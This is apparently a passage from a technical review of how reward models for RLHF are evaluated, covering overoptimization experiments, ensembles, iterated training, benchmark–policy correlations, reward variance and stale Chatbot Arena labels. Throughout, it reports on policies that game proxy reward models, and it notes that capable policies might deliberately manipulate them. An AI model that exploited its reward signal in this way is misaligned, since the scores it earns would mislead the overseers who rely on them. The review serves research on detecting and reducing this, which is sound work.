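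One of their sample prompts, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", shows both gaps. With n = 10, the proxy's top choice is "A sponge", which has a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100, the top choice is a sentence about tornadoes and swirling debris, which has a higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. The experiment is designed to detect this kind of error. With n = 30,000, the top choice is a sentence about potholes damaging vehicles, which has a gold score of 0.55. By the experiment's definition, this is a better answer than "A sponge", and a reader could not tell from the results that it is worse.

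One riddle is weak evidence, but the same thing could happen on a larger scale because the gold reward model is an imperfect imitation of people. If the policy drifts towards responses that both the proxy and gold reward models score too highly, the gold score keeps rising and the experiment shows no overoptimization.

The researchers' other main worry is that their results might not transfer to real settings because reward models are correlated with one another. The gold and proxy models were all GPT-3 models, and models from one family may share blind spots that people do not have. In that case, real quality would peak earlier than the gold score does.

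"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also cautions against extrapolating its results to more capable policies. The models it tested were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and its formulas may break down for policies that can. This matters more now than it did in 2022, since current models are far more capable than a GPT-3 model with 6 billion parameters.

### Ensembles under a frozen gold

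Coste and colleagues used this design to test a remedy for overoptimization. They trained five proxies on the same data, differing only in random seed, and combined their scores in three ways: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. A flaw in one proxy should be harder to exploit if the others do not share it. The gold reward model had 7 billion parameters and was trained on human preferences from *AlpacaFarm*, a simulation framework released in 2023. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters.

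In best-of-n, taking the ensemble's lowest score or penalizing disagreement among its members eliminated overoptimization. The final gold score was about 30% higher than with a single proxy when the labels were clean, and up to about 75% higher with a quarter of the labels flipped at random. In PPO, these methods reduced overoptimization but needed a small KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy moves away from its starting point, to prevent it completely. Without an ensemble, the penalty had to be twenty times larger and noticeably reduced performance.

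They flipped the labels because human annotators often disagree with each other about a quarter of the time or more. Without this noise, they found best-of-n overoptimization hard to observe at all with up to 12,500 samples. In the worked example above, the gold score has fallen by only 0.03 at 12,500 samples, which may explain the difficulty. Whether an experiment of this size reveals overoptimization can depend on how much noise the experimenter adds.

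Random flips are also a crude model of human disagreement. Every pair has the same 25% chance of a wrong label, however obvious the better response is, and the errors do not favor any particular kind of response. Real raters disagree more about close pairs and may share a preference for, say, confident answers. Flipping labels therefore simulates careless raters, but not raters who share a bias or change their standards.

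Another lesson from these experiments is to train more than one proxy. Of the five trained on clean labels, some were overoptimized, but the one with the worst validation loss was not. With only one proxy, the conclusion would have depended on the random seed.

### Fresh feedback from an unchanging gold

In practice, developers often collect new preference pairs from the latest policy and retrain the reward model before continuing. Gao and colleagues extended their formula to this case. Suppose the policy covers the distance d in k equal rounds, with a new proxy for each. Every round then adds (d/k)(a − b·log(d/k)) to the gold score, and the k rounds together give:

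R = d(a − b·log d + b·log k)

Compared with a single round over the same distance, retraining adds b·d·log k.

The formula has two stated assumptions, that the coefficients a and b stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up. It also depends on an unstated assumption that the gold reward is the same in every round. Gains from rounds 1 and 4 can be added only if they are on the same scale and a response that counted as an improvement in round 1 still counts as one in round 4. In effect, the formula estimates the benefit of replacing stale responses when the labels stay valid. With human raters whose standards change, some of the early gains could disappear.

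Even in that setting, the formula is optimistic because it implies that k rounds, each stopped at its peak, reach k times the gold score of one round, with no diminishing returns. Gao and colleagues did not test this and listed it as future work.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran the experiment for four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 prompts twice, the gold labelled the pairs, and a new proxy guided 6,000 steps of PPO. The gold in every round was the AlpacaFarm reward model that Coste and colleagues had used. The policy had 410 million parameters and the proxies had 70 or 160 million. At these sizes, the four rounds took about 35 hours on one GPU, and scoring the results with the gold took another 18 hours.

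Retraining helped considerably. In the first round, the gold score collapsed beyond about 200 nats and fell below that of the starting policy. When every round restarted from the original policy, the gold score stayed positive by the fourth round, even at large distances. But most methods improved little after the third round, and none of the methods tried eliminated overoptimization.

The best approach was to train each new proxy on the pairs from all rounds so far. Part of that advantage comes from having more data, since the fourth proxy had four times as many pairs as the first. But a proxy trained only on the newest 1,000 pairs also did much better than the first-round proxy, which had the same amount of data. This is good evidence that the newer responses themselves help.

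Restarting from the original policy was also the most reliable choice. Policies that continued from the previous round's result often failed to recover from earlier overoptimization, and in one such setup the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. This contradicts the assumption that a and b stay the same, although it is not an entirely fair test of the formula because the rounds ran for a fixed number of steps instead of stopping at the peak.

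Wolf and colleagues describe iterated training as retraining on updated human feedback, but in their simulation the same judge labels new responses in each round. In the notation introduced earlier, M changes while t and G stay fixed. The results therefore support collecting pairs from newer policies, but they cannot show whether asking people again would help further. Testing that would require a gold reward model that changes between rounds.

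### Choosing the gold

Benchmark rankings influence which of the many public reward models researchers choose. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) use Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 as the gold reward model for their smaller policies and describe it as one of the top performers on RewardBench. For larger policies, they use GPT-4.1 Nano, a small general-purpose OpenAI model, instead.

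Choosing a gold reward model by its benchmark rank brings the benchmark's weaknesses into the experiment. For example, contaminated training data had inflated some RewardBench scores, and Skywork reward models did badly on RM-Bench's Hard comparisons, in which the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style. If the gold reward model also favors elaborate style, a policy that learns to write elaborate but less accurate answers would appear to improve.

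Ono and colleagues also use the gold reward model to choose the settings for every method they compare, and then report scores from the same model. Because they treat all methods the same way, this does not obviously favor their own, but it makes every method look better than it would in practice, where developers have no gold reward model to tune against.

Their results help show which findings carry over to other gold models. Overoptimization does carry over, since ordinary reinforcement learning on prompts from AlpacaFarm left policies worse than when they started under both gold models. The share of responses that beat a human-written reference fell from 37.8% to 26.9% for the smaller policy, as judged by the Skywork model, and from 47.9% to 42.3% for the larger one, as judged by GPT-4.1 Nano.

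The remedies carry over less well. Ono and colleagues tried the disagreement penalty that had worked for Coste and colleagues, and on one summarization task it produced a win rate of 6.1%, compared with 15.7% for the starting policy. They used three smaller proxies instead of five full-sized ones to keep the total size equal, which probably hurt the result. The method proposed by Dai and colleagues kept the gold score rising in their own experiments, but in a single run with the smaller AlpacaFarm policy it ended at 31.3%, below the starting 37.8%. These papers use different gold reward models, tasks, policies, proxies and training algorithms, so we can't tell how much the choice of gold contributes to their conflicting results. Isolating its effect requires changing only the gold, which researchers have since done by rotating the role among ten models.

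The basic design is still in use. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (October 2026) studies reward models that write out their judgments as text, and it uses a learned gold reward model to determine which policy is better.

### Checking the gold against people

The simplest check on a gold reward model is to measure how often it agrees with human labels it was not trained on. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) uses an 8-billion-parameter gold model that reaches 75.2% on validation data, which the paper describes as a high correlation with human preferences. This is about as high as could be expected, since human annotators typically agree with each other only 60% to 75% of the time, according to Coste and colleagues.

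But this figure describes ordinary responses from existing datasets. The experiment depends on how the gold scores heavily optimized responses, on which reward models tend to be less accurate. The gold has an advantage over the proxy because the policy is not optimizing against it. Still, the gold may agree well with people at the start of the curve but poorly by the end.

A better check is to use another judge after optimization. The same paper also compares its policies using GPT-4 on 256 prompts. With 256 prompts, a win rate has a margin of error of about 6 points, which is small enough to confirm large differences between methods but not small ones.

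Dai and colleagues dropped the gold altogether for one test. They trained a reward model directly on an existing preference dataset, optimized policies against it, and had GPT-4o compare the results after 79 and 158 training steps. Against the starting policy, the win rates were:

| Method | After 79 steps | After 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| Lowest score of an ensemble | 53.2% | 51.8% |
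| Dai and colleagues' method | 57.5% | 61.5% |

The reward model's own scores rose throughout for all three. The pattern from the gold experiments therefore appears here too, even with a judge that had no part in creating the setup's labels. It is fairly weak, though. The paper calls PPO's decline severe, but the later version still won 47.4% of direct comparisons with the earlier one. The paper also calls these results human evaluation, but the only judge was GPT-4o, so it remains unclear whether people would agree.

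*AlpacaFarm* (2023) comes closest to testing whether results from a gold reward model hold for human judgments. It trained models with various methods on both simulated and human feedback, and the methods ranked in much the same order. This supports using simulations to choose between training methods. It is weaker support for using a gold reward model, because AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators are prompted language models with added noise, not a single frozen reward model. The similar rankings also don't show that the gold score peaks at the same point as human approval.

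To check whether people also prefer the policy at the gold's peak, an experimenter could save the policy there and again well past it, then have people compare the two versions' responses without knowing which is which. If people prefer the peak version 55% of the time, about 800 comparisons give an 80% chance of detecting that preference. A difference as small as the one GPT-4o found between the two PPO versions would take about 2,900. Both are well below the 12,190 votes that Frick and colleagues collected.

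## Checking whether a static score predicts the trained policy

Even if people's standards never change and every label in a benchmark is right, the reward model with the higher score may not produce the better policy, because every training step changes the responses that the reward model has to score.

Researchers optimize a policy against each of several reward models, then compare the policies' performance with the reward models' static scores. They have found a fairly strong link between the two for best-of-n and a much weaker one for reinforcement learning.

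### Policy regret and the normalised drop ratio

Policy regret is the quality a developer loses by optimizing against an imperfect reward model. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, define it using a gold reward model as the truth. J(π) is the average gold score of the responses from policy π. Among all policies within a given KL distance of the starting policy, some policy has the highest average and some policy the lowest:

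Regret = (J(best) − J(π)) / (J(best) − J(worst))

A regret of 0 means that π is as good as any policy within that distance, and 1 means that it is as bad as any.

Nobody can search through all possible policies, so Wen and colleagues use a substitute, the normalised drop ratio (NDR). They optimize two copies of the starting policy π₀ with identical settings. One copy trains against the proxy and becomes π, while the other trains against the gold and becomes π*:

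NDR = (J(π) − J(π₀)) / (J(π*) − J(π₀))

Suppose the starting policy has an average gold score of 0.2, the policy trained against the gold reward reaches 1.2, and the policy trained against the proxy reaches 0.8. The NDR is 0.6/1.0 = 0.6, so training against the proxy produced 60% of the gain from training against the gold reward. If overoptimization had lowered the proxy-trained policy's score to 0.1, the NDR would be −0.1. If the best policy within reach scores 1.2 and the worst scores −0.8, the regret for the policy scoring 0.8 is 0.4/2.0 = 0.2.

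A higher drop ratio means a smaller loss, despite the name. The ratio can exceed 1 because a policy sometimes improves faster when trained against a proxy than when trained against the gold reward.

### Ten reward models that take turns as the gold

Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each model served as the gold for the other nine, which gave 90 gold-proxy pairs. For each pair, the researchers measured how often the proxy ranked RewardBench's responses in the same order as the gold, and compared this accuracy with the NDR.

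The rank correlation between accuracy and NDR was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Proxies with similar accuracy often had quite different NDRs. The average of 1/rank for the most accurate proxy's policy is more relevant to someone who simply picks that proxy. It was 0.63 for best-of-n and 0.52 for PPO, where a policy that always came second would get 0.5.

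These correlations probably overstate how well accuracy predicts the trained policy. The ten models differed only in how noisy their labels were, which makes them easier to rank than public reward models, which also differ in their base models, training data and biases.

The choice of gold mattered even among these near-identical models. When the gold was the model trained on clean labels, the gold score hardly fell as n increased in best-of-n sampling. When the gold was a model trained with 15% of its labels flipped, the score fell for nearly every proxy, including proxies with similar accuracy. A researcher who used only the first gold could have concluded that overoptimization was not a problem.

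If a proxy's only fault were the bell-shaped noise described earlier, its accuracy would determine what fraction of a rise in proxy score is a real gain. Wen and colleagues calculate this relationship numerically, but it also has an exact form:

Real fraction = sin²(180° × (accuracy − 0.5))

If noise were the only problem, half of any proxy gain would be real at 75% accuracy, and about 90% of it would be real at 90% accuracy. Some measured results clearly departed from this curve, so noise was not the only problem here either.

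Wen and colleagues also tried to make accuracy more predictive by changing the test:

- **Matching the prompts.** For best-of-n on math prompts, accuracy on math had a correlation of 0.61 with the NDR, while accuracy on other categories managed only 0.24 to 0.34. In PPO, matching the category did not help in the same way.
- **Matching the difficulty.** Best-of-n results were easiest to predict from pairs that set a middling response against a poor one. For PPO, pairs with a very good response and a middling one worked better, probably because PPO pushes the policy further towards high scores.
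- **Adding responses.** Going from two responses per prompt to five raised the correlation from about 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. With a fixed budget of simulated human comparisons, extra responses still helped somewhat for best-of-n but made no significant difference for PPO.

### RewardBench 2 and the policy's lineage

Malik and colleagues tested the same link with reward models that differ in more than label noise. For best-of-n, they sampled sixteen responses per prompt from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a model trained on demonstrations but not yet on preferences, and used 113 reward models to select among them. The tasks covered math, code, factual questions and following instructions. Average task results correlated with RewardBench 2 scores at 0.87.

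They chose this fairly weak policy deliberately, because stronger ones answered so many questions correctly that the reward models had too little to choose between. The 0.87 therefore applies to a policy that makes many mistakes, and the relationship will probably be weaker for a stronger policy.

For PPO, they trained the same policy against 17 reward models. Its average over nine tasks was 54.1 before training.

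| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine from the policy's lineage, trained on similar prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Two from the policy's lineage, trained on other prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Three trained on reversed labels | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

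The nine reward models in the first row differ by up to 19 points on RewardBench 2, but the policies trained with them differ by only 1.2 points. The best policy came from a reward model that scored 55.6. The highest-scoring reward model, at 72.9, barely improved the policy. It comes from a different lineage, that of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which shares a base model with the Tulu policy but which a different developer trained further in a different way.

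The three Llama-based reward models were the best of the 17 at best-of-16 sampling but among the worst in PPO, so the 17 models have no single ranking that a benchmark could recover.

The published scores give a correlation of about 0.72 between RewardBench 2 and PPO results across all 17 models. Without the three models trained on reversed labels, the correlation is about −0.72. The top scorers also happened to have the wrong lineage, so the negative correlation doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful.

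The experiment has two limitations. All three mismatched models are built on the same Llama model, so other mismatches may do less damage. Malik and colleagues also report the best checkpoint from each set of PPO runs, which hides any later decline and may partly explain why the nine matched models look equally good. They advise copying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model and applying it to one's own base model, instead of downloading the reward model.

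### Human votes on the trained policies

Both of these experiments measure policies with a gold reward model or automatic tests. In the experiment described earlier, Frick and colleagues trained one Llama model against each of nine reward models and measured the resulting policies with human votes.

The resulting policies had Chatbot Arena ratings from 1172 to 1216, while the model they all started from had 1178. Four of the nine reward models produced no improvement that voters could detect.

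Plain accuracy on individual human votes predicted these ratings best, with a correlation of 0.77. Using each reward model's score on its weakest categories instead of its average score raised the correlation to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit any area where the reward model is weak during training.

How well a reward model ranked the benchmark's 20 response models had almost no correlation with the trained policies' ratings. *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, a summary by LMArena, the organisation behind Chatbot Arena, shows that Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B reproduced the human ranking of the 20 models almost perfectly on hard prompts, with a correlation of 0.95. But it picked the winner of individual comparisons only 56.6% of the time, less often than a crude baseline based on verbosity, and its policy was rated 1173. Errors that cancel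 out over thousands of comparisons still affect training, because the policy learns from each comparison separately.

The correlation of 0.77 is uncertain. With nine models, the 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, and Frick and colleagues compared many metrics and prompt categories before naming the best. Two related reward models, Athene-RM-70B and Athene-RM-8B, also strongly affect the result. On the hard prompts, the correlation between accuracy and rating calculated from the published figures is about 0.71, but only 0.28 without those two models.

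Among these nine models, higher scores on the first RewardBench tended to go with lower human ratings. Frick and colleagues had picked popular models that did well on RewardBench, so the range of scores was narrow and the negative correlation could have been due to chance. Even so, by September 2024 a developer could no longer use the top of that leaderboard to choose between reward models.

### More accurate judges and weaker policies

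*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* reports the clearest reversal. Its policies are trained to write short stories, with rewards from judges that write their verdicts as text. The gold reward comes from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fine-tuned to predict which of two Reddit stories received more votes. This model agrees with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs.

The researchers used the gold to label training pairs for two kinds of smaller judge. Thinking judges are trained with reinforcement learning and write out their reasoning before the verdict, while answer-only judges are trained on labelled examples and give just the verdict. To train a policy, they generated two stories from it for each prompt, used a judge to pick one, and updated the policy with direct preference optimization before generating new stories.

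Thinking judges agreed with the gold more often than answer-only judges did at every size tested. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained by the answer-only judge reached a higher peak in the gold's ratings. The exception was the smallest policy. The average lead for policies trained by answer-only judges was 126 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 67% of the time. In five of the eight comparisons, the interval for this lead was entirely above zero, although these intervals leave out variation between training runs.

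Further training raised a thinking judge's accuracy from 79.2% to 82.3%, but the later version produced a worse policy. In another run, a policy's gold rating fell from 803 to 501 while the rating from the thinking judge used to train it kept rising.

All of these results depend on the gold reward's scores for the stories, and there is some reason to doubt those scores. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the answer-only judge's policy at its peak began with the same line, yet the gold reward still scored that policy well above its counterpart.

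In a follow-up, a larger Qwen3 model compared the two kinds of policy on 40 prompts in each of two settings. The answer-only policies won 17 of 40 comparisons in one setting and 25 of 40 in the other. Overall, they won 42 of 80 (52.5%, with a 95% interval from 41.7% to 63.1%), so the follow-up does not show which kind of policy is better.

The answer-only advantage may be smaller than the gold's ratings suggest. The ratings for these two settings imply that the answer-only side should win about 60 of the 80 comparisons, or 75%, which is well above the interval. Either the second judge was much less consistent or part of the advantage reflects the gold's own preferences. The gold is itself an answer-only Qwen3 model, so it may share preferences with the answer-only judges.

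The reversal is therefore well supported for this gold model, but the evidence does not yet show that it holds for actual story quality. The same applies to the comparison between the 79.2% and 82.3% judges. Testing this would require gold models from other families, or human readers who don't know which policy wrote which story. Rotating the gold model, as Wen and colleagues did, would not be enough if all the candidates shared a base model.

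*R-Align* (2026) provides some evidence from a broader set of tests. It trained an 8-billion-parameter policy separately with two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that had similar scores on three benchmarks, including RewardBench 2. The reward rose steadily in both runs. Average results on general, science, coding and instruction-following tasks kept improving with Qwen3-14B but collapsed with RRM-32B. The comparison covers only one pair of reward models, but it shows that similar benchmark scores don't guarantee similar training results.

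### Why accuracy and training results come apart

One reason is that the policy produces responses unlike those in the test. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from an existing dataset. The model that never saw the policy's responses was 76.2% accurate on the dataset but only 58.7% accurate on the policy's responses. The model trained entirely on the policy's responses was 63.0% accurate on the dataset and 66.0% accurate on the policy's responses. A benchmark made of stored responses would have ranked the first model far ahead, although it was less accurate on the responses this policy produced.

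Wen and colleagues, by contrast, found that taking test responses from the policy did not consistently improve predictions. The two results are compatible. Random label flips should make a reward model worse on all kinds of responses, so almost any test set would detect the decline. The models that Razin and colleagues compared had learned from different kinds of responses, so they differed in which responses they judged poorly.

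The kind of errors a reward model makes also matters. Two reward models can both have 80% accuracy and still train different policies. If one makes its mistakes at random, they push the policy in different directions and largely cancel out, but if the other's mistakes all favor the longer response, they add up and the policy learns to write at length. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) tries to correct for this by weighting errors in the accuracy score by how much harm they do in training. These weighted scores usually predict the trained policy better than ordinary accuracy does, but the correlation can still be weak.

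The other main reason is that accuracy ignores how far apart the scores are. Razin and colleagues call the relevant quantity reward variance, meaning the variance of a reward model's scores over the responses that the policy is likely to produce. Suppose a policy usually gives one of four responses, equally often, and compare two reward models:

| Response, from worst to best | First model's score | Second model's score |
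|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.82 | 0.30 |
| D | 0.83 | 1.00 |

The first model ranks all six pairs correctly. The second puts B and C in the wrong order, so its accuracy is 83%. But the variance of its scores is about 0.13, compared with 0.000125 for the first model, so the first gives the policy very little signal about which response to favor. Rescaling the first model's scores may not help if the model also gives scores near −1 to gibberish that the policy never writes, because those scores already take up most of the range.

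Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power of −1/3. The variances in the example differ by a factor of about 1,000, so the minimum time for the first model is about ten times as long, other things being equal. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small training steps, so they also tested the idea on real models.

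For this test, they added a sixth reward model to the five above. It ranked every pair exactly as the gold did, but they had compressed its scores to lower their variance. The policy improved much more slowly with this model than with less accurate ones. During the first couple of passes through the data, one of the proxies outperformed the gold. After one pass, the gain in gold score had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on the stored responses. Its correlation with the average of variance and accuracy was 0.94.

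The negative figure for accuracy comes from only six reward models, one of them built to make the point, so it should not be taken as typical. The advantage of high variance applies mainly to short training runs. When Razin and colleagues trained for longer, the gold score levelled off sooner with the proxies and sometimes fell. In an experiment with public reward models, training on the one with the highest variance produced the largest gain in that model's own score, but the model was inaccurate and the gold score did not rise accordingly.

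Variance also helps explain why accuracy predicts the results of best-of-n better than those of reinforcement learning. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice, however close together its scores are. In reinforcement learning, the size of the differences between scores affects each update.

Because variance depends on the policy's responses, the same reward model can work well for one policy and badly for another. Razin and colleagues found that the best of four public reward models changed with the starting policy, which a leaderboard with a single ranking cannot show. This may also partly explain the lineage problem that Malik and colleagues found, although they did not test that explanation. Their Llama-based reward models were good at choosing among the starting policy's responses, so the problem probably comes from the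 spread of the models' scores or from what happens as the policy changes.

### Designing a test around overoptimization

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) examines which test designs predict how a reward model behaves under optimization. It uses math problems, where a correct answer can serve as the truth, so no learned gold reward is needed.

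Their measure, γ, compares the curves for true and proxy reward as best-of-n moves further from the starting policy. It is the area between the two curves divided by the area under the true curve, so a γ of 0 means that the curves coincide. To measure it, each reward model had to score 1,024 responses to each of 500 problems, or over 500,000 responses.

They therefore tested 16 cheaper designs on 14 public reward models. The table gives r², the share of the variation in γ that each design's scores account for, with one of their two policies:

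| Correct responses | Incorrect responses | r² |
|---|---|---|
| One, written by a person | One, from GPT-4 without preference training | 0.03 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | Three style variants of one GPT-4o response | 0.21 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | Three, from randomly chosen models | 0.92 |
| Three, from randomly chosen models | Three, from randomly chosen models | 0.94 |

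The first row shows the design of RewardBench's math section, where human solutions average 219 tokens (word fragments) and machine-written ones average 407. A reward model can therefore tell correct solutions from incorrect ones by length alone. Replacing the human solutions and drawing the errors from many models made the test far more informative. Adding style variants of a single response helped little because they all contain the same mistake.

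These gains are much larger than those Wen and colleagues got from extra responses. Kim and colleagues compared public reward models with different weaknesses, which a varied set of errors is more likely to expose. Their designs also use the same math problems as γ, so a benchmark with other prompts would probably predict γ less well.

They warn against choosing the design with the highest r² for γ. One design with an r² close to 0.9 explained 74% of the variation in PPO results, while another explained more than 83%. γ comes from best-of-n, so a design tuned too closely to it can miss what matters in PPO.

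Similar caution applies to correlations that developers report for their own benchmarks. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, reports that its scores correlate much more strongly with best-of-n and PPO results than other benchmarks' scores do. This is useful to someone building a personalized assistant, but the correlation depends on the policies and tasks the developers chose. The same is true of RewardBench 2 and PPE, so the correlations reported for the three benchmarks cannot be compared directly.

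### Using a static score as a filter

Static scores are still useful. Malik and colleagues conclude that a good score is a prerequisite for good training results, though not a guarantee. Training with their worst reward model, which scored 6.1% on RewardBench 2, lowered the policy's score from 54.1 to 38.0. A developer who had run the benchmark first would have avoided that training run. The benchmark takes about eight minutes for an 8-billion-parameter reward model.

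Higher accuracy also reduces some of the damage from long training. Razin and colleagues found that policies trained with more accurate reward models usually reached a given gold score while moving less from the starting policy, which gives less opportunity for overoptimization.

The evidence supports using a benchmark to reject weak candidates, but not to choose among the good ones. In the PPO experiment, matched reward models that scored 49.8 or more all worked about equally well, while one that scored 42.0 did noticeably worse. The cutoff for that policy and training method is therefore between 42.0 and 49.8, and other setups will have different cutoffs. For best-of-n, differences among high scores deserve more weight, especially when the benchmark prompts are like those the system will receive.

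For reinforcement learning, a developer can then compare the remaining reward models on a few hundred fresh responses from the policy. The developer can label these responses to measure each reward model's accuracy on them, and can use the same scores, once they are on a common scale, to compare reward variance. Reward models from the policy's own lineage are the safer choice. If the scores don't settle the choice, the developer can do two or three short training runs and have people compare the resulting policies.

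## Checking whether the preference labels have gone stale

A preference label records what someone preferred on a particular day. If most people would now choose the other response, a reward model that has learned current preferences loses a point on that pair. How much this distorts a benchmark depends on how many labels are outdated and whether some reward models match them more often than others do.

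### How outdated labels change a score

Suppose a reward model agrees with people's current preferences on a share *a* of the pairs, and a share *f* of the benchmark's labels has flipped since someone collected them. On the unflipped pairs, the model matches the label whenever it is right. On the flipped pairs, it matches the label only when it is wrong. If the flips are unrelated to the model's mistakes, its benchmark score is:

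Score = (1 − f)a + f(1 − a) = f + a(1 − 2f)

If 10% of the preference labels are now wrong (f = 0.10), a reward model with a true accuracy of 90% scores 82%, and one with a true accuracy of 85% scores 78%. Both scores move towards 50%, but the models stay in the same order. The gap between them shrinks from 5 points to 4, so detecting it takes about 56% more pairs.

*First-Order In-Context Shapley* audited Anthropic's HH-RLHF test set, and its results can be used to test the formula, although the audit corrected apparent errors, not changed preferences. It reversed 142 of about 8,500 labels and dropped 49 pairs. The paper then tested four versions of a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, each trained on differently cleaned data. The four scored between 68.45% and 68.96% on the original labels and between 69.18% and 69.77% on the repaired ones, in the same order both times. For the lowest-scoring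 version, the formula predicts 68.5% on the original labels, close to the measured 68.45%. The prediction is accurate here because that model did about as well on the 142 reversed pairs (69.0%) as on the whole set (69.2%).

The order can change when the flips are related to the models' mistakes. Take 100 pairs, 10 of which have flipped:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 90 unchanged pairs | 80 | 83 |
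| Matches the old label on the 10 flipped pairs | 10 | 2 |
| Matches the current preference on the 10 flipped pairs | 0 | 8 |
| **Score on old labels** | **90** | **85** |
| **Score on current labels** | **80** | **91** |

A developer who trusted the old labels would choose model A, which is 11 points worse by current preferences.

Flipped labels can change the accuracy gap between two models by at most twice the share of labels that flipped. If 10% flipped, a lead of more than 20 percentage points can't reverse. On a benchmark with 100 labels, a 5-point lead would reverse if the leader matched three more of the ten outdated labels than its rival did.

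Real changes in taste are more likely to resemble this second case. Suppose people liked long answers with headings when they labelled a benchmark but now prefer short ones. The flipped labels would mostly be on pairs that differ in length. A reward model trained on preference data from the same period would match most of the old labels on those pairs, while one trained on recent data would not. The first model would then score higher on the benchmark because its training data is out of date.

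### Rising standards on Chatbot Arena

In November 2026, Chen and colleagues published the largest study of whether people's verdicts change. It used votes from Chatbot Arena, where visitors can vote for either of two answers, call a tie, or say both are bad. The study included only votes comparing models that do not change, such as dated versions of GPT-4 and models with published weights. This left 1,260,967 blind votes on 2,231 pairs of models, cast between May 2023 and August 2024. The researchers compared each pair only with itself over time, so the arrival of better models could not affect the result.

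For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% over the whole period and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 2024, when visitors cast 92% of the votes, it rose by 1.91 points a month. The share of ties did not change, so the extra "both are bad" votes came from people who would otherwise have picked a winner.

The site-wide share of "both are bad" votes changed little, from 19.4% in May 2023 to 20.6% in August 2024, because the models improved while people became harder to satisfy. A team that tracked only this share would have concluded that standards were stable.

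Chen and colleagues tested several other explanations:

- **Harder prompts.** Accounting for the language, subject and difficulty of the prompts lowers the trend only to about 1.6 points a month. On easy English prompts it is 1.3.
- **Changes to the website.** The trend stays between 1.0 and 2.6 points a month within the periods between changes to the voting page.
- **Changes in how companies run the models.** Among models whose answers stayed about the same length, which suggests stable settings, the trend is 1.2 points a month.
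- **Different voters.** Among voters seen over at least a month, the same voter's share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.9 points a month. When the same voter judged the same two models more than a month apart, the rise was 2.3 points a month, though this estimate comes from only 11,642 votes.

People who started voting later were also stricter from the start. The chance that a voter's first vote was "both are bad" rose by 1.25 percentage points per month. The evidence that people's standards changed is therefore strong, but it has two weaknesses. The study identifies voters by network address, so one "voter" may be a household or an office. The voting records also contain no prompt text, so some of the rise could come from changes in the prompts that the site's difficulty tags miss. Whether the models themselves made people stricter is a separate question.

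The stronger model won 66.7% of the votes that picked a winner. Its share showed a flat trend over about seven months in 2024, with a 95% interval that allows a change of at most 1.9 points in either direction, while "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. The trend for 2023 is less clear. The stronger model's share fell in the first months, to as much as 9.4 points below its May 2023 level, and from December 2023 it stayed 4 to 6 points below that level. These comparisons rely on few early votes about a few early models, so they are weak evidence that relative preferences changed, but they are a reason not to call those preferences stable over the whole period.

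### Why comparisons age better than ratings

Chen and colleagues explain the difference with a simple model of a vote. The voter judges the quality of each answer and has a minimum standard. If both answers fall below the standard, the voter rejects both. Otherwise the voter picks the better one.

Suppose a voter rates answer A 6 and answer B 5. With a standard of 4, the voter picks A. If the standard rises to 7, the voter rejects both. An "acceptable" label on A is then wrong, but the label "A is better than B" is still correct.

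If raters' standards rise over time, preference pairs built from separate ratings can have the wrong winner. When raters score both responses in the same month, a stricter standard lowers both ratings but doesn't change their order. When they rate one response in 2023 and the other in 2024, the response rated in 2024 is at a disadvantage and may lose even if it is better. A developer who combines ratings from different periods should therefore build pairs only within a period, or first correct for the drift using ratings of models that have not changed.

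These findings apply most directly to the human votes in PPE, which also come from Chatbot Arena. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), whose reward models include RewardBench 2's highest scorer, calls PPE reliable because PPE scores correlate with training results. This correlation is a good reason to use PPE, but it cannot show that the labels still match people's preferences, because the votes on the trained policies date from the same year as the votes in the benchmark.

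### What a flat average can hide

The flat trend in 2024 does not prove that individual labels stayed valid. Suppose the stronger model wins 67 of 100 comparisons, and people judge the same 100 again a year later. Ten verdicts switch from the stronger model to the weaker one, and ten switch the other way. The stronger model still wins 67, but 20% of the old labels are now wrong. By the formula above, a reward model with a true accuracy of 90% would score 74% on the old labels.

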